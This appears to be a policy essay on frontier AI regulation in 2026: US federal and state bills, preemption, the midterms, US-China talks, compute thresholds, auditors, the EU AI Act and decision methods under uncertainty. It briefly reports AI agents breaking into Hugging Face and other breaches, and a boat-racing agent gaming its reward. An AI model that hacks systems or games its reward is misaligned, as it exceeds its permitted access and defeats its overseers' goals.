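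Days later, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft bill in the House of Representatives. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), large developers would have to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the bill's safety requirements. In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers opposed the freeze. Doug Fiefia, the author of the Utah bill, later told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His complaint has some force, because at the doubling times METR has measured, AI systems' time horizons would double between five and twelve times in three years.

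Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements as risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, and says they vary with the developer's size. The bill covered only developers that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Section 9(b) would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on those developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

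The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Plans for audits and emergency powers were now in a bipartisan bill, and state plans on the same subjects were again at risk.

### The summer incidents and the September accord

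In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and further breaches involving AI agents became public over the following weeks. These incidents met Birkland's conditions fairly well. Many people already distrusted AI, a break-in at a named company is easier to grasp than a forecast of one, and safety groups had been campaigning in Washington for some time. Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft a month before the break-in, so Congress already had a proposal to consider.

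Plans for incident reporting gained the most support. The National Law Review reports that Democratic committee leaders in the House asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Senator Maria Cantwell, in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, called for mandatory reports and independent audits before release. Her list of reportable events included losing control of autonomous agents, which few politicians would have put in a bill a year or two earlier. Other members proposed making developers liable when their agents hack someone. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with a bill to pause advanced AI development until the government sets up a new agency.

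The president preferred voluntary commitments, and on 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord covering internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord made outside auditing more politically respectable, but it gave regulators no power to punish a company that violated it. It may also have weakened the case for legislation, since opponents could now say that companies were already doing what a binding law would require. By early December, Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law. In Kingdon's terms, the incidents had put AI safety on the agenda without producing a decision.

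### The November midterms

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. AI had been a campaign issue mainly because of data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community, according to *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin).

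The local results were just as lopsided. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 ballot measures on restricting data centres in ten states, of which voters rejected only one. One investment analyst called the elections more a referendum on AI than on Trump.

That seems too strong, because voters ranked the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy as greater concerns. News reports also differ on whether the NBC question was about data centres or about "AI and data centers", and neither wording distinguishes voters who fear losing control of AI from those who fear higher electricity bills.

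Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favouring rapid AI development. To know whether those records lost them votes, one would also need to know what share of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. If most did, the figure is weak evidence that the records hurt the candidates who lost.

The 2026 midterms show a limit to large technology companies' political power. Signé cites research that describes these companies as able to influence problems, proposals and politics at once, through lobbying, research funding and control of digital platforms. Yet *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that campaign groups that favoured AI struggled to turn their spending into victories. In South Carolina, Senator Darlene Graham received $4.5 million in AI money and lost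 to a challenger who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

Anyone planning rules on frontier models needs to know whether anger about data centres will carry over to AI safety. One finding in Signé's review suggests that it may not do so by itself. Schiff (2024) studied attention to AI on social media and in Congress, and found that the public led policymakers on AI's economic effects but not on its ethical implications. Newsweek's ratings of members of Congress also suggest this, since the two parties differed clearly on data centres but had similar average positions on AI safety and regulation. A planner can therefore infer more about future data-centre policy than about future safety policy from a change of majority, although the new committee chairs may matter more than the party averages.

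Even on data centres, Congress did not simply follow the voters. On 20 November, the outgoing Senate voted 62 to 33, with fourteen Democrats in favour, for a bill that would speed up federal approvals for projects on public land, including data centres. Supporters said it would bring down the cost of living, and it would also help renewable energy projects, which may explain why it still had enough support to pass the Senate after the election. Utah Public Radio's *Passionate debate in the House as bipartisan BAAJA bill takes a step* (2026) reports that the House cleared the way for debate on the bill on 1 December.

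### From a ceiling to a floor

The clearest change in frontier AI policy came on 19 November, when Trahan released a summary of a rewritten FRONTIER Act. The original Section 9(b) would have capped the duties states could impose in the areas it covered. The new version would create *floor preemption*, under which state laws stand if they protect people more than the federal law does and are overridden if they protect people less.

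If the federal law required companies to report a serious incident within three days, a ceiling would prevent a state from requiring a report within one day. A floor would allow the one-day rule, but a state law allowing ten days would lapse. A floor therefore makes early state work much safer, because a strict state law, such as one requiring developers to publish safety plans, could survive a later federal one. Companies that had hoped for a single national rulebook would lose most of what they wanted.

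A federal floor leaves a difficult question about who decides which law is more protective. A state might require more audits than the federal law but fewer incident reports, and a court would have to compare the two. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so nobody could check how she proposed to settle this.

Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Between June and November, the leading House proposal changed from freezing state laws on AI development to protecting the stricter ones. A company or state agency that had built its plans around the June text would have had to redo them within six months.

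### Why the election may change little

The new majorities are large, but most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to get past a *filibuster*, a procedure that lets a minority block a vote. Trump can also veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

| Hurdle | Votes needed if every member votes | Democratic seats | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
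| Passing the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| Ending a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Democrats therefore need some Republican votes for almost any AI law, and many more for one Trump opposes. This makes Trahan's rewrite risky. The stricter text should appeal to her own party, but she may lose the support of the Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act, and the bill's chances in the Senate depended partly on its being bipartisan.

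The National Law Review gives two further reasons to expect gridlock. Democrats agree that AI companies need rules but disagree on which ones, with proposals ranging from technical standards to a federal charter like a bank's. Attention will also soon move to the 2028 presidential election. Lau and colleagues describe a third obstacle. Some incoming House chairs have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take power from their own committees.

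There are reasons to expect some movement on AI legislation. In an October survey, 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation, and Republicans who have just lost badly may reconsider their position. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to assess AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. Supporters of a measure can attach it to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill, a tactic Kingdon noticed decades ago. According to the National Law Review, legislation on children's online safety and chip export controls has the best chance of passing, and comprehensive legislation may not pass unless there is a major AI incident.

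Some plans do not need the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which could force companies to reveal internal tests and unreported accidents. States can also act without Congress. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states. Anyone who already has a bill drafted may be able to pass it sooner in a state legislature, and would lose less if Congress later sets a minimum standard that states can exceed.

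### How politics changes the technology

The summer incidents show AI changing politics, but political decisions also affect AI development. Leading models need very large numbers of advanced chips, and the US government decides which chips companies may sell to China. Any estimate of how far Chinese developers trail American ones therefore depends partly on a guess about American policy.

US policy on selling AI chips to China has been hard to predict. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, officials had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but none had been shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted its H200 shipments to China. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent computing power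 on restricted chips located in other countries.

Congress was by then considering stricter measures, partly because of a scandal involving a chip executive that no forecaster would have predicted. Lau and colleagues describe how the scandal strengthened an existing push in both parties to add chip controls to the defence bill. One proposal would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Its supporters had drafted it before the scandal, so they were ready when the mood changed, much as Kingdon would have advised.

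Politics can also affect the technology through investment. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due to open by 2030, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on building more. The election results unsettled investors. If construction slows, developers will have less computing power than they expected, and forecasts that extrapolate from past growth will be too high. But companies may build in other states, and a slowdown in the United States would not necessarily reduce demand for computing. Planners who treat the growth of computing power as purely technical are assuming that voters and legislators will continue to permit it.

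### Cooperation between the United States and China

Until September 2026, a plan that relied on cooperation between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, had little basis. That month, Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

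By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing the dialogue as established. In a speech quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said the two governments were setting up a direct line so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. This greatly helped technical plans for shared testing methods and incident warnings, because the two governments now had a forum for them. But a warning line only helps if the side that has the accident decides to use it, and neither government has promised to let the other inspect its laboratories.

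After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites China's state news agency, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding on military decisions did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither side could easily hold the other to it, and a later president could interpret it differently or ignore it.

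Plans for a binding treaty made much less progress. That same month, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The two governments are trying to cooperate on accidents while competing over the technology. A dispute about chips could end the dialogue before it produces anything.

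Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war. Researchers can write those scenarios now, without waiting for a treaty, and negotiators would need them to say which military decisions a human must make.

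## How early rules miss their target and how they can be made adjustable

A law that survives several elections can still fail because the technology has changed since it was written. Lawmakers start with a goal they cannot measure directly, such as stopping AI from helping terrorists build weapons. They therefore write a measurable stand-in into law, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model. As developers find new ways to build models, the stand-in stops identifying the ones lawmakers were worried about.

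The legal researchers Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock call this the *governance misspecification problem*, in an article of the same name. They took the word "misspecification" from AI safety research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming that it would score them by racing well. The system instead steered in tight circles to collect the same bonuses over and over, crashed into other boats and never finished the course.

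Stand-ins are often worth using despite their imperfect fit. Some drivers are safe at 60 miles per hour and others are dangerous at 40, but a limit of 55 is far easier for drivers to follow and police to enforce than an instruction to "drive safely". Problems arise when the fit gets much worse and nobody changes the rule. The rule may then be *underinclusive*, meaning that it misses cases it should cover, or *overinclusive*, meaning that it covers cases it shouldn't.

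Haste probably makes a bad choice of stand-in more likely. After OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the US Senate to create an agency to license advanced AI, Rodolfa, Surani and colleagues (2023) warned in *AI Regulatory Alignment* that hurried proposals may "distract, fail, or backfire".

### Home taping and driverless cars

Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to settle a long argument between record companies, which held that copying music at home was illegal, and makers of recording equipment, which held that it was legal. The Act let people copy music but added a royalty to the price of digital recording equipment. Congress expected digital audio tape recorders to become common in American homes and wrote a long, detailed definition with those machines in mind. The definition excluded recordings stored on anything that also held computer programs, such as a hard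 drive.

Digital tape never became popular with households. They kept music on computers instead, and the recording industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player. A federal appeals court ruled that the Act did not cover the Rio because it copied files only from a hard drive. The judges accepted that their ruling would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any manufacturer could avoid the royalty by passing the music through a computer first. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* puts the Act's useful life at less than six years.

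The definition was a worse mistake than the prediction about tape, which anyone might have gotten wrong. It was so specific that judges could not extend it to anything else. But broad definitions can fail too. In 2011, Nevada became the first state to regulate driverless cars, and it defined them so broadly that the law also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another.

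### SB 1047 and the 100-million-dollar test

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month, but events soon tested its definitions.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. According to thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, an earlier draft also covered any model that the developer expected to be about as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That wording would have covered a cheap model with the same abilities. But it required developers to predict a model's abilities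 before training it, which they cannot do reliably, and legislators replaced it with the $100 million threshold.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of the time. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. They conclude that R1 would have made SB 1047's cost test more or less obsolete within months.

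The $6 million figure excludes the further training that turned the base model into R1, earlier experiments, researchers' salaries and the purchase of the chips. It therefore does not show that a newcomer could build a similar model for that amount. However, SB 1047 also counted only the computing used in training, so most of these omissions would not have changed whether the bill covered R1. The further training would have had to cost more than $94 million to bring R1 within the bill.

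R1 would probably have fallen below the operations threshold too. The bill's two figures imply a price of about $1 million for every 10²⁴ operations, and at that price $6 million buys 6% of the threshold. From 2027, a state agency could have lowered the operations figure by regulation, but it could not have changed the $100 million floor. The floor's only automatic change was an annual adjustment for inflation, so it would have tended to rise while the cost of training a model of a given ability fell.

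Legislators deliberately made the floor hard to change. The state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reassured critics that it "cannot be altered except by future legislative action". Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the cost test to convince startups that the bill would affect only very large businesses. Such a promise is credible only if it is hard to break, so legislators won support for the bill by making it harder to correct.

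"Obsolete" still seems too strong, because the bill would have continued to cover leading American developers, which were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model. But it would have missed the companies some months behind them, whose models can also be dangerous.

### Why lawmakers use compute thresholds

Most rules for frontier models still rely on a compute threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order set it at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California's SB 53, a transparency law passed in 2025, and the FRONTIER Act in Congress also use 10²⁶, while the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. The tenfold gap between the American and European figures equals only about 15 to 20 months of growth at the rate training compute for leading models has been growing.

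The main attraction of a threshold based on training operations is that a regulator can impose duties before a dangerous model exists, because a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before starting it. The regulator also does not need a reliable test for the danger. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* accepts that Biden's order almost certainly needed a proxy of this kind.

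Cheaper chips and better algorithms then make the threshold less effective. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple model to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. If the cost of training frontier models fell at the same rate, a model that cost $100 million to train could be matched for $500,000 four years later. Frontier training costs may well not fall that fast, but even a much slower decline would matter while a statute is in force.

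As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to cross a fixed compute threshold, including some that lawmakers meant to leave alone. As algorithms improve, developers can build dangerous models below it. No single threshold solves both problems, because raising it spares smaller companies but also exempts a larger number of dangerous models, and lowering it does the reverse.

Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. If lawmakers want to cover the few most capable models at any given time, they should raise it as the industry grows. If they want to cover every model that could help someone build a weapon, they should lower it as algorithms improve. Winter and Bullock's article recommends writing the purpose into the statute. This seems especially useful for thresholds, because an official told only to "update" a number would not know which way to move it. There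 is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work, although courts have relied on them in some important cases.

Counting the operations can be hard too. Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that SB 53 seems to count all the computation used to make a model, including later *fine-tuning* (further training for a particular use). Airbnb makes heavy use of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen to answer customers' questions, it might technically become a frontier developer, but neither Airbnb nor the regulator could be sure, because Alibaba did not disclose how much computation it used.

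SB 53 also has a revenue test. According to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, any developer above the compute threshold must publish a basic report on each model it releases, but only those with revenue above $500 million must publish a full safety framework. The revenue test protects startups better than SB 1047's cost test did, because a company's revenue does not fall when training gets cheaper. It does not protect a large company such as Airbnb, and it imposes only light duties on a small company with a dangerous model.

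### Letting an agency update the definition

Winter and Bullock's preferred fix is for the legislature to describe in general terms what it wants to cover, and for an agency to set and revise the exact definition. An agency can usually change a regulation faster than a legislature can pass a new bill.

American chip controls show how a motivated agency can adjust a rule that missed its target. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified two of its best chips to stay within the limits and sold those instead. On 17 October 2023, the department banned the modified chips too, with a rule that skipped the usual 30-day wait and took effect in less than a week. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that if companies redesigned a chip around the limit again, she would control it "the very next day", though this first revision had taken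 about a year.

Earlier controls on supercomputers went worse. In 1991, the US government restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon caught up, and officials raised the limit six times, to 85,000 million by the end of 2000, a more than 400-fold increase in nine years. Officials revised the number quickly, but by the late 1990s buyers could link many ordinary machines into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. Limiting the speed of a single machine then achieved very little, whatever the limit was, but the government kept the measure until 2006.

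An AI agency that can change only the compute threshold could end up in the same position. No adjustment to a training threshold would have captured the recent acceleration at Anthropic, for example. Being able to switch to a different measure, such as test results or the share of research that AI performs, matters more than being able to revise a number. It is also a much broader power, and legislators have good reasons to hesitate before delegating it.

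One objection to letting an agency adjust the rules is that it weakens democratic control. Voters can remove a legislator but not an agency's technical staff, whose decisions could affect the whole economy. Winter and Bullock concede that this worry is reasonable, and propose limiting what the agency may decide and keeping it under the supervision of elected officials. An agency can also act faster by skipping public comment on a new rule, but the public then loses its chance to object.

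The US Supreme Court has made broad delegation to agencies riskier. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. A federal statute that expressly lets an agency reset one threshold for one stated purpose should be fairly safe under both rulings, but one that only told an agency to regulate "dangerous AI" probably would not be.

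Companies' complaint is more practical, because they plan large training runs many months ahead and an agency could change the threshold in the meantime. A regulator can reduce this problem by giving advance notice of changes or exempting runs that have already begun, but either measure slows the response to a new danger.

California has moved away from delegation. An earlier version of SB 53 let the state's attorney general adjust the definition of the developers it covered. To address opponents' concerns, legislators replaced this power with an annual report from the Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes to the legislature. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue cut-off from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The worry that companies will lobby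 an agency for favourable updates is reasonable, but these changes show that opponents can win concessions from a legislature too.

### Review dates and expiry clauses

A *review clause* requires officials to check at fixed intervals whether a rule still serves its purpose. SB 53's annual report is an example. Such reviews can reveal, before a scandal does, that a stand-in has stopped working. In the United States, however, agencies often treat them as a formality, and even a good review changes nothing if nobody has to act on it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* notes that reviews often work well in other countries, so the problem may be how American agencies conduct them.

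An *expiry clause*, or sunset clause, is a stronger measure because it ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Lawmakers then have to look at the rule again, and an obsolete rule lapses without a repeal. But a useful rule can lapse the same way. Because of the filibuster, 41 senators could end a federal safety requirement by blocking a vote to renew it. Companies that expect a rule to lapse also have less reason to spend money complying with it.

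The most important choice in either kind of clause is therefore what happens if nobody acts. Under SB 1047, if the agency had not set a new operations figure by January 2027, the old one would have stayed in force. That seems the right default for a duty that protects the public at modest cost. An expiry date makes more sense where the greater danger is that a temporary measure becomes permanent, as with emergency powers or the three-year freeze on state laws in the June draft of the federal bill.

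### Duties set by outcome

Lawmakers can also require the result they want instead of a stand-in for it. The Sherman Act, the foundation of American competition law, declares contracts in restraint of trade illegal without listing the forbidden contracts, and it has been in force since 1890.

SB 1047 partly worked this way. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid enabling mass casualties or comparable harm, and let them design most of the details of their own safety plans. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* defends this approach as flexible and technically informed, and notes that developers already owe a duty of reasonable care under ordinary liability law. What counts as reasonable can change as safety methods improve, without amending the law. But the bill still used a stand-in to decide which developers had to comply, so a flexible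 duty would not have helped with a model like R1.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes this idea much further. It argues that the general principles judges have developed over centuries can handle new technologies, and that statutes written for one technology are "brittle", protect established companies and suppress experiments. The Audio Home Recording Act is a good example of such a statute.

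The argument is weaker for catastrophic risks, because courts mostly act after someone has been harmed, and a company could not pay damages that exceed its assets. Winter and Bullock think liability is one of the main reasons AI companies take care at all, but doubt that existing law gives them strong enough incentives.

Rules with general wording can also miss their target because they are too broad or unclear. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization". Read literally, it covers people who share a password with a partner or check social media at work. Prosecutors charged several people for breaking a website's terms of service or their employer's computer policy before courts narrowed the law. An AI company under a vague duty could likewise wait years for a court to clarify it, and a cautious company might meanwhile spend far more on compliance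 than a reckless one.

### Licensed private verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue that legislatures and regulators lack the technical knowledge to write good AI rules. They propose that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators, which the government would license and supervise. These regulators could hire specialists and change their methods much faster than a ministry can. Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield was working with OpenAI at the time, so both had ties to companies the scheme would regulate. A later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2026), traces the idea to a paper they published in December 2019.

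California enacted a much weaker version of the idea almost seven years later. SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, directs a state agency to designate expert auditors as *independent verification organizations*. Legislators had removed most of the incentives to use them along the way, as the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show:

| Version of SB 813 | What a developer would gain from certification |
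|---|---|
| First AI version | A defence against liability if its AI injured someone |
| Next version | A presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove |
| Enacted law | A court may consider the audit, but the audit does not settle the case |

(The bill started out as a proposal about how long occupational therapists should keep their records.)

The liability defence would have given developers a reason to look for a lenient verifier, because they would have chosen and paid the organisation that could protect them from lawsuits. Removing the defence reduces this danger, but it also leaves developers with little reason to hire a verifier. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that nobody has to hire one to develop or use AI in California. Hadfield and Clark's scheme depends on compulsory purchase, so SB 813 is a weak test of it.

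SB 813 is better designed as an adjustable rule. The agency must publish criteria for verifiers by 1 January 2028 and regularly revise them as technology and best practice change, so the statute itself contains no technical standard that could go out of date. The agency must also create procedures for suspending a verifier that lacks independence, competence or adequate cybersecurity. However, it may not publish the criteria until almost 16 months after the signing, enough time for AI systems' time horizons to double between two and five times at the rates METR has measured. The enacted law also lacks an early draft's three-year limit on each licence, after which the verifier would have had to earn a renewal.

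A companion law, AB 1405, covers auditors more widely. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and after that only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not assess their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during an audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from working for the company for a year after the audit. The enacted version lets them join as soon as the audit ends, so an auditor who hopes for a job there has a reason to be lenient.

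The register will also cost money to run. The agency told the Senate Committee on Appropriations that an earlier version would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to *AB 1405* (2025).

Private verification gives outside groups another route to influence. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, an organisation outside the legislature, as the source of the bill. The bill also requires working groups on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The state needs these engineers' knowledge, but their employers will be subject to the standards they recommend. Legislators tried to offset this conflict of interest by including rivals, which helps when the companies' interests differ but not when they all want weaker standards.

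### How adjustable the EU's AI Act has been

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to build adjustment into an AI law. It gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to change some parts by itself. The rest can change only through a new law that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both approve. As enacted in 2024, the Act divided the main parts as follows:

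| Part of the Act | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| The 10²⁵ compute threshold | The Commission |
| The list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | The Commission, within set criteria |
| The list of banned practices | Parliament and Council |
| The definition of a general-purpose AI model | Parliament and Council |
| The dates on which duties begin | Parliament and Council |

The Act handles its compute threshold better than SB 1047 did. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, but the developer can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is comparably capable. A powerful model trained with relatively little compute, like R1, could therefore come under the rules without any change to the threshold.

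The Act also partly answers the democratic objection to delegation. Either Parliament or the Council can block a change the Commission makes. The Commission's power lasts five years at a time and renews automatically unless one of them objects, so elected politicians can end it, but it doesn't lapse if they are deadlocked.

The fixed definitions have caused more trouble. The strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models, not to the companies that make them, and the Commission cannot change that. Winter and Bullock note that it is often unclear whether a company that modifies a model has created a new model, with all the duties that follow, or just a new version of the old one. The Commission's own AI Office has called this "a difficult question with potentially large economic implications".

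The start dates were the first fixed part to change. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The Commission could not move the date by itself, so it had to propose an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

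The EU can evidently amend even the fixed parts of the Act quickly when enough governments and companies want it to. The Omnibus passed about eight months after the Commission proposed it, compared with about 39 months for the original Act. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, so a fast amendment can tighten the rules as well as relax them. But those bans had few opponents, and nobody yet knows whether the EU could move as quickly to impose a costly duty that industry opposed.

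The delay was also unfair to companies that had prepared for the original deadline. They had already paid for work that their slower competitors could put off for another year or more, and they may wait as well the next time the EU sets a deadline.

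## Choosing measures that hold up in many futures

Adjustable rules make mistakes easier to correct, but officials still have to decide which measures to start with, and experts disagree too much about AI to give them agreed probabilities. Several methods exist for comparing measures without such probabilities, but they sometimes lead to different choices, so officials also have to decide which method to use.

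### Comparing three measures

In this invented example, a government can require strict licences for frontier models now, wait, or build evaluation capacity, meaning a public agency with the staff and equipment to test models. AI progress may be slow, fast with safety methods that work, or fast without them. The scores show net benefit to the public in made-up units, with negative scores indicating net harm.

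| Measure | Slow progress | Fast progress, working safety methods | Fast progress, no working safety methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict licensing now | −4 | 2 | 6 |
| Waiting | 0 | −2 | −10 |
| Building evaluation capacity | −1 | 3 | 3 |

Licensing burdens companies for little benefit if progress is slow, but it does the most good in the most dangerous future. Waiting has no downside if progress is slow, but it would be disastrous in the most dangerous future. The testing agency wastes a little money if nobody needs it and helps moderately if progress is fast.

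*Expected value* is the average of a measure's scores, weighted by the probability of each future. If V(m, f) is the score of measure m in future f, and p(f) is the probability of that future, then:

EV(m) = Σ p(f) × V(m, f), summed over all futures

If the three futures are equally likely, evaluation capacity scores about 1.7, licensing 1.3 and waiting −4. An official who worries more about the dangerous future may still prefer licensing. Comparing the two formulas shows that licensing has the highest expected value when:

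p(fast, no working safety) > 0.25 + 0.5 × p(slow)

An official who gives slow progress a 20% chance should therefore choose licensing if she thinks the dangerous future is more than 35% likely. That threshold falls to 25% if she rules out slow progress, and it never exceeds 50%. Waiting can be best only if slow progress is more than 83% likely. Forecasts of AI differ so widely that well-informed officials could defend any of the three choices.

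Officials who cannot agree on probabilities can compare *regret* instead. A measure's regret in a given future is how far it falls short of the best measure for that future:

R(m, f) = (highest score of any measure in f) − V(m, f)

The *minimax regret* rule then selects the measure whose largest regret, max R(m, f), is smallest.

| Measure | Slow | Fast, working safety | Fast, no working safety | Largest regret |
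|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict licensing now | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Waiting | 0 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| Building evaluation capacity | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Evaluation capacity comes out narrowly ahead, without anyone having to estimate a probability. But regret only compares the available measures with each other. A measure can have zero regret and still lead to a bad outcome, because all the alternatives may be worse (Popper, 2022, *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*).

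*Satisficing*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means looking for a measure that is good enough. Officials set a minimum acceptable score, t, and choose the measure that reaches it in the most futures:

N(m) = the number of futures in which V(m, f) ≥ t

If the minimum acceptable score is −1, evaluation capacity reaches it in all three futures, licensing in two and waiting in one. If the minimum is 5, only licensing reaches it, and only in the dangerous future. Officials can therefore change which measure reaches the minimum in the most futures by changing the minimum, so they should set it before they see the scores.

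### When the next government repeals the law

These scores assume that licensing stays in force. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that a new government repeals the law early enough that the country gets the same payoffs as waiting. Each licensing score becomes the average of its old score and the score for waiting, so the row changes from (−4, 2, 6) to (−2, 0, −2). The largest regrets are now 5 for licensing, 13 for waiting and 1 for evaluation capacity.

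Evaluation capacity now beats licensing in all three futures, so licensing can't be the best choice however likely each future is. Even a 19% chance of repeal would cancel licensing's advantage in the dangerous future, the only one where it had an advantage. An advocate of licensing therefore has to argue both that the law will work and that it will survive.

The calculation favors evaluation capacity because it leaves out the chance that a new government would abolish the testing agency too. If that happened half the time, the largest regrets would be 2 for licensing, 8 for waiting and 1.5 for evaluation capacity. Evaluation capacity would still rank first, but by so little that a small change in the invented scores could reverse the result.

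Averaging also relies on a probability, the 50% chance of repeal, although the method is meant to avoid probabilities. Officials who refuse to estimate that chance can instead consider each of the three futures with and without repeal, which gives six. If only licensing is at risk of repeal, its largest regret is then 13. This occurs in the future where progress is fast and dangerous, the law is gone and the government never built the agency. Averaging had reduced this regret to 5 by combining the bad case with a good one.

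### Robust decision making

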